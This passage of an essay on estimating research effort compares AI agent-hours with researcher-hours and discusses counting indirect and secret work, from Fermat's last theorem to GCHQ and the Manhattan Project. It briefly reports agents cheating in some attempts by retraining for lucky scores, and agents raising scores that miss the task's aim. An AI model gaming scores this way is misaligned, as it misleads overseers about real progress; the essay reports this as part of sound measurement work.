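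We can turn this into a conversion rate. Five agents running for 6.4 hours make 32 agent-hours, and 28 researchers with up to eight hours each, spread over seven failures, make at most 32 researcher-hours per failure. On that reckoning, an agent-hour was worth at least as much as a researcher-hour. The agents' 32 hours cost about $128, against up to $4,800 for the researchers. (The $4 rate covers only the running of the agents, so the chips for training are extra.)

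But the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure, which took about 75 hours of chip time, while the researchers had to submit their ideas untested. Some of the agents' advantage must come from what they learned in those experiments. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

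The safeguards also had gaps. All ten winning models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score, but none of these attempts produced a winning method. They also note that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better than their 28 participants, given more time and stronger incentives.

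In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Much more work went into the released model, but Sonnet was optimising for this audit, so the seven-point gap probably understates the difference.

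### Measurements inside AI companies

Laboratories that use agents every day offer evidence on a larger scale, though they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes this as three days of research output for every day that people work, but OpenAI measured running time, not output.

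OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, these amounts would pay for half a researcher-day at the median and nearly six at the 90th percentile. OpenAI defines researchers broadly, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

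The company also used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Crediting the agents with the full human time for such a task would therefore count some of the researchers' work twice.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the speed of the whole process by how fast Anthropic's models were rising on an index of benchmark scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March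 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer ones could be faster or slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust.

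Even if the speed of progress has doubled, the amount of research labour may have risen by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubling. Progress in AI comes from better software and from more training computation. If only the software side has sped up, it must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Software improvements in turn need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

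speed of software progress = constant × √(labour × computation for experiments)

With computation unchanged, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so software progress that is two to three times as fast needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the estimate very uncertain, and squaring the speed-up adds to the uncertainty. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and squaring those figures, without Cotra's other adjustments, gives 1.7 to 9 times as much labour.

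Cotra's tenfold figure means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Matching this by hiring would take about 22 times as many people if λ is 0.75, and more than 300 times as many if λ is 0.4. The conversion to researcher-years therefore depends on whether we count the ten years of work each person does in a year or the larger number of people needed to get the same result in that year.

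Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's estimate but adds little support for it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so it would need about 43 chip-hours to match what the best human attempt did with 100. This ratio measures savings in computation and does not directly measure how many hours of human work Claude replaced.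 The efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any conversion rate based on it would soon be out of date.

### Copies of the same model

The most serious objection to adding up agent-hours is that a thousand attempts by one model are not independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training methods and data, so their errors are correlated.

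Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can find the key idea needed to solve a problem, and that if it can, each agent running it has a 1% chance of solving the problem (both figures are invented). If the model can find the idea, the chance that 500 agents all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. After 500 failures we should therefore be more than 99% sure that this model cannot find it. We would learn almost nothing new about the problem from another 500 attempts, and a different model or a person might still solve it quickly.

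In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But when the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents produced more unusual ones. The winning method did much better in an audit of power seeking but worse in one of sycophancy. Human researchers also share teachers, fashions and blind spots, so a count of research effort should include AI work but discount repeated attempts by both people and agents.

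### Tasks that are easy to check

Most of these measurements use tasks with a clear score, which suit AI because an agent can try something, see the result and try again hundreds of times. Many research questions have no such score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which agents produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes per run, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got a wrong impression, and the scores the agents were raising often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

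*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Such research would add agent-hours to the count but set the field back.

Some problems have a reliable check, though. A computer can verify a proof line by line, so an agent-hour of successful work on Navier–Stokes is progress even if nobody understands how the agents got there. An exchange rate based on mathematics or benchmark scores may be reasonable for other problems with a reliable check, but it would probably overvalue AI work on a question like whether an AI system is hiding its goals.

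### Experiments and human judgement

Faster coding and reading may not help much if researchers still have to wait for experiments or decisions. Kwa discusses the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. A reader of his argument noted that if this other work takes half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double their useful output of code, as Amdahl's law implies. OpenAI likewise expects the pace of progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, and reports that high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents do.

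Some evidence suggests that AI is easing these bottlenecks. Choosing better experiments, as in *TasteVal*, gets more research out of the same chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But judging which questions are worth answering seems to be harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

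Bottlenecks are a good reason not to multiply researcher-years by the speedup in one activity, but the agents' work is still some evidence of difficulty. If agents try ten times as many approaches without success, more attempts to solve the problem have failed, even if a person still takes a week to decide what to try next.

### Human work inside the model

Human researchers start from the existing literature, and an AI agent may also start with knowledge that took people centuries to build up, because its model learned from the same writing. The 440 years for Navier–Stokes leave out that earlier work, just as a mathematician's researcher-years leave out her schooling, so the figure can look misleadingly small as a measure of what the solution required. If the count already includes the people who wrote the earlier papers on a problem, adding their work because a model learned from it would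 count it twice.

Training a model is a separate cost, which we can divide among everything the model does. If training cost $1 billion and a run used one ten-thousandth of the model's lifetime work (both figures are invented), the run's share would be $100,000, only about 3% of the $3.5 million estimated above. The share would be much larger if the model were trained specially for one problem, and the count should then include training.

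## Whether work aimed at other problems should count

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem with mathematics that other people had largely developed for other purposes. Most solutions draw on such indirect effort, meaning work aimed at other problems. Anyone who measures the effort behind a solution has to decide how much indirect effort to include, and that decision can change the total by a factor of ten.

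### Three rules for drawing the line

The easiest rule to apply is to count only direct effort, the work of people who were trying to solve the problem. They can usually tell us what they were working on, and an hour spent on a single problem counts only toward that problem. The rule also suits a funder, who pays for direct work and gets everyone else's results free. But if researchers solve a problem in a few months with a method that took others decades to develop, this rule makes the problem look easy.

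A full-dependence rule counts all the earlier work a solution relied on. This is the right total for estimating how much effort a problem would take starting from nothing. It would also help someone who is using an earlier drug to estimate the work needed to develop one for a disease that nobody understands. The earlier drug may have taken only a few years of chemistry because biologists had already spent decades studying the disease it treats. But the rule has no natural stopping point. Applied to Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it would also count the development of algebra, printing and Arabic numerals.

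Cotton-Barratt proposes a compromise in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*. He would count a fraction of the outside work, according to how much dedicated effort it seems equivalent to. If 1,000 researcher-years on another subject saved the people working on the problem 50, they count as 50:

total effort = direct effort + dedicated effort that outside work replaced

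This replacement rule fits the formulas for the chance of success best, because the extra researcher-year a funder is considering would also be dedicated to the problem. With 5,000 researcher-years of direct effort and an upper limit of 1,000,000, one more researcher-year had a 1 in 26,500 chance of success. If outside work had replaced another 5,000 dedicated researcher-years, the chance would be 1 / (10,000 × ln 100), or 1 in 46,000.

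The fraction is hard to estimate. Cotton-Barratt tried the rule on anti-ageing medicine, defining the problem as how to stop most of the ageing processes in cells. The SENS Foundation, which works on exactly this problem, had a budget of about $4 million a year. The world probably spent a few billion dollars a year on stem cell research, but only some of it was relevant, and some basic science might help a little. He estimated the total at $1 billion a year and thought this could be ten times too high or too low. With that total, doubling the foundation's budget would have increased spending on the problem by only 0.4%. Combined with his guesses about the benefits and the chance of success, the estimate implies a cost of about $114 for each additional year of healthy life. A tenfold error in the total in either direction would make that about $11 or $1,140.

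### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies from the 1960s traced finished technologies back to the research behind them and reached opposite conclusions about the value of research without a practical aim.

For Project Hindsight, the Defense Department had teams of scientists and engineers examine 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes the method. Each team looked for science and technology that the system's predecessor had not used. It asked the current users where they had got the idea, then asked the people they named, and so on until it reached the originator. The teams counted events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710, by the report's estimate a third to a half of what a more exhaustive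 search might have found. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3% came from undirected research, which aims just to extend knowledge.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a good deal of undirected research, responded with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covers five innovations, which are magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). TRACES concludes that all five originated in "nonmission" research, done without regard to its application. About 70% of the events in the study were nonmission research.

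The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight did not look back far enough. Its teams ignored everything before 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with their first commercial use in the early 1950s. Hindsight's data suggest that the cutoff mattered. Results from directed basic research reached a weapon after about nine years, but some from undirected research took 20 or more, and many of those slower results would have come before the cutoff.

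We can estimate how much difference the cutoff made. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones happened at least 20 years before the innovation. If all the other events had the same timing as the mission-oriented ones, a 20-year limit would leave 21 nonmission events and 19 others out of every 100 events, and the nonmission share would fall from 70% to 53%. That is a substantial drop, but 53% is still far above Hindsight's figures.

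Most of the gap must have other causes. Hindsight studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, whose scientific basis was often old, while TRACES studied new inventions. TRACES also stopped at the first version of each invention, but Hindsight followed its systems through development, when engineers do most of the work. For the Minuteman II missile, 60% of the events came after development had begun. The studies also distinguished science from technology differently. Hindsight had a detailed scheme, in which a new material counted as technology, whereas each TRACES team used its own judgement and could have called the same work nonmission research. Each study's result favoured its sponsor's budget, which is a reason to distrust both sets of labels.

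Each result is a reasonable count of effort for a different purpose. Hindsight measured the effort needed to get from one weapon to the next, which is useful to someone planning another upgrade. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned against using Hindsight's findings to judge the value of older knowledge as a whole. Someone who wants to create a new kind of device needs a longer history, like the ones in TRACES.

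When separating direct from indirect effort, the aim of the work matters more than whether it was science or engineering. Hindsight gave undirected research almost no credit, yet 39% of the useful events it identified did not have a specific systems requirement as their objective.

Neither study gives effort in researcher-years, because both count events and treat large and small pieces of work alike. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected that Hindsight gave the transistor the same weight as a minor advance. Tracing backwards from a success also misses attempts that led nowhere.

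According to Hindsight's final report, people who merely wanted a smaller, more rugged amplifier probably could not have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. They would have had to develop that physics themselves, without knowing that they needed it. Outside work can therefore replace more dedicated effort than went into it, so the "fraction" in Cotton-Barratt's rule can be more than one.

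### Medical advances and new drugs

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine. With help from experts, they selected 529 key articles that had made possible ten major advances in treating heart and lung diseases. They classified 62% of the articles as basic research, a figure that research funders often cited, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003).

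The 41% of articles that were not clinically oriented when the research was done is the more relevant figure here. The 62% figure for basic research overstates the share of indirect work, because basic research can be direct effort, as when a physiologist studies the lung in order to treat a lung disease. At least 21% of the key articles must have been both basic and clinically oriented.

Both figures may be unreliable. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the method, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then used citations to trace the research behind five advances identified by a survey of experts, and found that only 2–21% of that research was basic. They warned that this range should be treated with caution because their own method had serious limitations.

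The choice of sources depends heavily on who makes it. In a 1972 study of industrial innovations, Langrish and co-authors gave one another the same sets of facts, asked what the origin of each innovation was, and got different answers.

Using citations to decide which work counts requires less personal judgment, but citations connect a great deal of research. In 2017 Ahmadpoor and Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles and measured the shortest chain of citations between them. They could trace 61% of the patents back to an article and 80% of the cited articles forward to a patent. Linked patents and articles were typically two to four steps apart. If every article cites 20 others, three steps back from a single article can reach 8,000, so the full-dependence rule soon includes a large part of science.

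A citation also doesn't show that the later work depended on the earlier work. Patent citations mainly serve to mark the legal limits of an invention, and they miss much of the science behind it. In surveys by Tijssen and by Callaert and co-authors, 30–65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no scientific papers.

Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and her co-authors measured indirect effort in dollars of NIH funding. They searched PubMed for papers that named a drug, which they treated as applied research, and for papers that named only its biological target, the molecule it acts on, which they treated as basic research. They then added up the NIH grants behind those papers. Their 2018 study of the 210 drugs approved in 2010–2016 found more than $100 billion of funding. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, 2023)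 extended the analysis to 356 drugs approved in 2010–2019 and found $187 billion, 83% of it for basic research.

The averages can show how each rule changes the total if we treat research on the drug as direct effort and research on its target as indirect. Per drug, the NIH spent $52 million on applied research, an estimated $75 million on trials of other drugs that failed, and $1,345 million on basic research on the target. An average target served 2.85 drugs, so Cleary and colleagues also calculated the total with the cost of basic research divided among them, which gives $1,345 million / 2.85 = $472 million per drug. This is a rough substitute for Cotton-Barratt's rule, because it doesn't estimate what a dedicated programme would have spent. The last column adds $1.5 billion, DiMasi and co-authors' estimate of what companies spent on an average drug, including the cost of failures.

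| Work counted | NIH spending per drug | NIH and company spending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effort only | $127 million | $1.6 billion |
| Direct effort and a share of the basic research | $599 million | $2.1 billion |
| Direct effort and all the basic research | $1,472 million | $3.0 billion |

The choice of rule changes the NIH total almost twelvefold, but changes the combined total by less than a factor of two, because companies do so much direct work. (DiMasi's drugs were approved in 1990–2010, so the combination is only approximate.)

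These sums probably include some irrelevant research, since a paper can mention a molecule without helping anyone make a drug. They also omit relevant research from before 2000, when the grant data begin. For a drug approved in 2010, that leaves about ten years of history, even less than Hindsight covered.

Far fewer of the same drugs depend on NIH funding under a stricter test. Cleary and colleagues found NIH-funded research behind 354 of the 356 drugs, but *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* reports that only 34 of the 313 listed in the patent databases, or 11%, had a patent that came from NIH funding. Tracing public effort through patents alone would therefore miss it for nearly nine in ten of the listed drugs.

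### Fermat's last theorem under each rule

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For three centuries people worked on the claim directly and proved it only for particular values of n.

The eventual proof relied on work in a different subject. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura developed the modularity conjecture, which connects elliptic curves (a family of cubic equations) to modular forms (highly symmetrical functions). They were not trying to prove Fermat's theorem. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that was not modular. Jean-Pierre Serre made the idea precise, and Kenneth Ribet proved the link in 1986. After that, a proof of the modularity conjecture, even for a limited class of curves, would also prove Fermat's theorem.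 Wiles, who worked on this largely in private, announced such a proof in 1993 and repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor in 1994.

Nobody has a record of the researcher-years, so the ranges below are guesses that serve only to compare the rules.

| Work | Direct only | Replacement | Full dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the theorem before 1985 | 500–3,000 | 500–3,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Link from Frey to Ribet | 3–10 | 3–10 | 3–10 |
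| Wiles's proof, with Taylor | 8–10 | 8–10 | 8–10 |
| Work on the modularity conjecture to 1986 | 0 | 50–500 | 100–500 |
| Wider theory of curves, forms and related subjects | 0 | 100–3,000 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Total | 510–3,000 | 660–6,500 | 5,600–33,500 |

The replacement column assumes that people working only on Fermat would have had to repeat half to all of the work on the conjecture, and 2–10% of the work on the wider theory. These percentages are the weakest numbers in the table. A group with no interest in elliptic curves might never have developed the theory, in which case the percentages should be much higher.

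The direct count also has a problem, because it depends on what we decide Wiles was working on. He was proving part of the modularity conjecture, which is important in its own right, but he took it up to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If we classify work by subject instead of motive, his years count toward modularity, and the direct effort left on Fermat is almost entirely failed attempts.

A strict reading of full dependence would do the reverse and leave out most of the failures, since Wiles did not need them. The table keeps them because they are evidence of difficulty. (Some also proved useful elsewhere. Ernst Kummer's work on the theorem in the 1840s helped to found algebraic number theory, on which Wiles did rely.)

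### Tools that serve many problems

Computers, statistics and AI models contribute to thousands of problems. Ronald Fisher developed much of the theory of randomised experiments in the 1920s for research on crops, and medical researchers now use it in clinical trials. If we counted all the work a solution depends on, the total for every new drug would include Fisher's work and the whole history of computing. These additions would be so large that they would hide the differences in effort between one drug and another.

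When we compare two problems from the same period, we can usually leave out tools that both sets of researchers had. We can't do this when comparing a problem from 1900 with one from 2026, because a calculation that once kept an assistant busy for a year may now take a second. If we measure effort in 1900 terms, that calculation adds a year to the modern total. We could instead leave the tool out of past effort and lower our estimate of the work that remains, but adjusting both figures would count the same help twice.

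Adding up totals for several problems causes another kind of double counting. Hindsight found that over 80% of its events had uses in more than one weapon system. If we charge an event's full cost to each system that used it and then add up the totals, we count the same work more than once. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that any index of value for money would have to divide either the cost or the benefit among the users.

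There are several ways to divide it. Suppose researchers on problems A, B and C share a piece of software. A simple version that would do for A takes 100 researcher-years to write, a version good enough for B takes 300, and C needs the full version, which takes 600 and also serves the others. (All the figures are invented.)

- An average share divides the 600 equally, so each problem bears 200.
- A marginal share is the amount by which the cost would fall if one problem dropped out. Without A or B, the software would still cost 600, so their shares are zero. Without C, it would cost 300, so C's share is 300.
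- A Shapley share, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages the cost a problem adds over every order in which the problems could arrive. A adds 100 if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its share is 33.
- The replacement rule charges each problem what its researchers would have spent on their own version.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
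| Average | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Shapley | 33 | 133 | 433 | 600 |
| Replacement | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |

The average is simple, but it assigns A twice the effort its researchers would have put in on their own. Marginal shares leave half of the work out of the total. Shapley shares add up to the total and reflect how much work each problem requires, so they are the best choice for dividing a field's effort among its problems.

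Replacement is better for judging the difficulty of one problem. A needed 100 researcher-years of software whether or not B and C existed. The replacement figures add up to more than anyone spent, but this matters only if someone uses the total. Replacement also requires a guess about software that nobody wrote, whereas the average needs only the cost and the number of users, which is presumably why Cleary and colleagues could calculate an average.

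A contribution's share of the credit for a solution doesn't measure its share of the effort. If Fermat's Last Theorem could not have been solved without the modularity conjecture, Ribet's link and Wiles's proof, each has a marginal contribution of 100%. Shapley's method gives each a third of the credit. But the link took a few researcher-years, while the theory behind the conjecture took thousands.

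### Indirect work on unsolved problems

People can tell which outside work a solution used only after the problem is solved. In 1980, for example, a careful count of the effort on Fermat's last theorem would have left out work on the modularity conjecture, which was then about 25 years old, because no one had yet connected the two.

Suppose someone had repeated the count in 1986, after Ribet's proof. By the guesses above, the link would have added between 150 and 3,500 researcher-years of work, all done before the proof. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, the total rises from about 1,200 to 2,100. The theorem had just come within reach, but with an upper limit of 1,000,000, Cotton-Barratt's formula would lower the chance of success per researcher-year from 1 in 8,200 to 1 in 12,700.

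The mistake is to update only the estimate of past effort. Ribet's link also showed that much of the necessary work was already done and that a specific further result would complete the proof. That was strong evidence that little effort remained, so the whole distribution over difficulty should have shifted. When someone discovers that outside work is relevant, estimating the remaining work afresh is safer than adding the outside work to the old count.

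One could try to allow for undiscovered connections by weighting outside work by its chance of proving relevant. Suppose an open problem has ten neighbouring fields, each with 3,000 researcher-years behind it. Each field has a 5% chance of mattering, and if it did, its work would replace direct work on the problem equal to 20% of the field's own effort (again, invented figures). The expected addition is 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 3,000 = 300 researcher-years. But there is a 60% chance that none of the fields matters and the true addition is zero, and if any does matter, the addition is at least 600.

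This difference in knowledge distorts comparisons between solved and unsolved problems. Suppose earlier problems of some kind each took 2,000 researcher-years of direct effort, and outside work replaced another 6,000. An open problem of the same kind has had 2,000 researcher-years of direct effort so far. Compared with the full 8,000, it seems to have had only a quarter of the effort it needs, but it may already have benefited from outside work that nobody has recognised. Comparing only direct effort avoids this bias, and suggests that the open problem has already had as much direct effort as the others needed. This comparison can also mislead if the solution depends on outside work that has not been done yet.

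## How secret and unrecorded work distorts the count

Indirect work usually leaves a published record, even if nobody has noticed its relevance. Other work goes unpublished because governments classify their research, companies keep theirs secret, and some people work alone without telling their colleagues. Many people also give up on a problem without writing anything down.

If hidden work contributed to a solution, leaving it out makes the problem look easier than it was. If the problem is still unsolved, leaving out hidden failures makes the effort so far look too small and further work too promising. Suppose researchers have published the results of 5,000 researcher-years of failed work, and a secret group has read them all, added 5,000 researcher-years of its own and also failed (invented figures). With the usual upper limit of 1,000,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year has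 a 1 in 46,000 chance of success, but the public count implies 1 in 26,500. Researchers outside the group have an even lower chance, because they cannot start where the group stopped. If difficulty is a strict threshold, their next 5,000 researcher-years will only repeat the secret failure, so they have no chance of success in that time instead of the 13% they expect. In practice, luck or a new approach could still help them.

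A secret success causes the opposite error, because outsiders keep counting failures on a problem that somebody has already solved. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that people would recognise a success, and applying it to public information also assumes that they would announce one. With an invented lower limit of 50 researcher-years, the chance that 5,000 researcher-years were enough is 47%. If there is also a 20% chance (again invented) that whoever solved the problem would keep quiet, and nobody has announced a solution, the chance that somebody already has one is 0.2 × 0.47 / (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.53), or 15%.

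### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people once had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and armies found it expensive to deliver keys. Public-key cryptography lets the recipient publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a second key private for reading them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who worked with Ralph Merkle, published the idea in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, a practical method that relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes.

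GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, already had these results. Singh (1999) relates in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that the military asked James Ellis in early 1969 to look into how to distribute keys. Ellis found a clue in a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the receiver of a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker. Only the receiver knew the noise and could subtract it. Ellis proved that written messages could be protected in a similar way, but his proof used look-up tables too large to build.

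GCHQ's best people then spent three years looking for a practical mathematical function and failed. Clifford Cocks, a number theorist, joined in September 1973, heard about the problem about six weeks later and found what is essentially RSA in half an hour. His friend Malcolm Williamson spent five hours looking for a flaw in the idea and instead discovered the key exchange method that Diffie and Hellman later published.

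GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates of the internal reports, which show how far ahead the agency was.

| Discovery | GCHQ report | Public paper | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

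The last figure is too low because Williamson wrote up the method long after he thought of it. Singh says Williamson had it by 1975.

The disclosure corrects the dates but gives little idea of the effort. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that the released papers were incomplete and that GCHQ would not provide the originals. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, paraphrased some memoranda for Singh while hiding the pages behind the lid of his briefcase. Nobody has published how many people took part in the three-year search or how much time they spent on it. The successful attempt took half an hour, so counting only that attempt would understate the difficulty of discovering RSA.

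### One total or two measurements

Adding GCHQ's effort to the academics' gives the total effort spent on public-key cryptography, but it would overstate the difficulty, just as adding two runners' times would overstate how long it takes to run the course. Suppose GCHQ spent 4 researcher-years before it found RSA and the academics spent 6 (invented figures). These are two measurements of the same difficulty, with a geometric mean of about 5, while the sum is 10.

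The British and academic discoveries count as separate measurements only if neither group used the other's results. Singh considers the academics' discovery wholly independent, and Diffie seems to have heard a rumour of the British work only in the early 1980s. Campbell quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on anecdotes of number theory ideas leaking between secret and open research, but gives no evidence that public-key cryptography leaked. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that his agency had also discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has substantiated his claim, so it should not count as a third measurement.

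Calendar time allows a rough comparison without invented figures. By Singh's account, Ellis had the concept but still needed a suitable function by the end of 1969, and the Stanford group reached the same point in 1975. GCHQ then took nearly four years to find RSA, and the open researchers took about two. A twofold difference is small compared with the usual uncertainty about difficulty. Cocks found the answer in half an hour after three years of failure at GCHQ, which fits Wu's model, in which people need to hit on a good approach, better than a strict threshold.

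The two groups may not have solved the same problem, though. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding its significance. GCHQ missed digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message. Schneier also says that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to key management, but Ellis's account begins with that problem. GCHQ decided not to build the system because it was too expensive, and Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that this was the right judgement at the time. GCHQ's effort therefore measures the difficulty of finding a workable mathematical method, but if the problem is to build a system that strangers can use, GCHQ is a censored case, because it chose not to build one.

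### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a US standard in 1977. The company published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that the designers had guarded against a method of attack that the public did not yet know about.

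Differential cryptanalysis compares the encryption of two messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation called exclusive or (XOR), and the key cancels when an attacker compares the two results:

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages through the cipher's 16 rounds without knowing the key. Some patterns of differences are more likely than others, and a pair of messages that fits a likely pattern reveals part of the key. IBM chose the cipher's look-up tables to make such patterns rare, so the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

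The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 but kept it secret after talks with the NSA. Some of the ideas appeared in public in 1988, and several papers followed from 1990, including those by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. Someone who judged the strength of DES in 1985 from published attacks would have missed a serious one that the designers had already tried, and so would have undercounted the work on breaking DES.

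Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself. If all ten had worked on DES full time for three years (an invented duration), they would have spent 30 researcher-years, only some of them on this attack. That is a useful upper limit for the named team, but it excludes the consultants and the NSA. Companies have no general duty to open their records after a fixed time. IBM disclosed its work twenty years later, after outsiders had already published the method.

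### The Manhattan Project

The wartime programme to build the atomic bomb shows how much of the effort spent on a secret project can be recovered from accounts and staff records. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its cost at $1.89 billion through 1945. About 80% went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. The total depends little on which related costs are included. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* leaves out $76 million for modifying bombers and training their crews, which is less than 0.4% of its $20 billion total (both in 1996 dollars).

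The number of people is harder to interpret. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that employment peaked at 125,310, based on a once-secret personnel history. Turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 people had taken part by August 1945. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar total of more than 500,000.

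Wellerstein's figures allow a rough estimate of person-years, which neither the peak nor the total measures. He estimates that the project had to replace about 17% of its workers each month. If 125,000 of the hires filled new jobs, the other 360,000 were replacements, which implies 360,000 / 0.17, or 2.1 million months of work, about 180,000 person-years. Most of these people built or ran plants, so they would not count as researchers. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most, which makes 6,000 person-years over three years. Scientists elsewhere would add to this, but the count depends heavily on whether the problem was to design a bomb or to produce one.

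Early disclosures about the Manhattan Project gave a misleading picture of where the effort had gone. The Smyth Report, the official account, concentrated on physics because much of it was already known abroad, and left out the harder chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. When a government releases only what is safe to disclose, the published work is unlikely to be representative of the whole.

### Private work and abandoned attempts

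Andrew Wiles worked alone on Fermat's last theorem for seven years from 1986. In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, he explains that too many spectators would have spoiled his concentration, so he told his wife about the work but not his colleagues.

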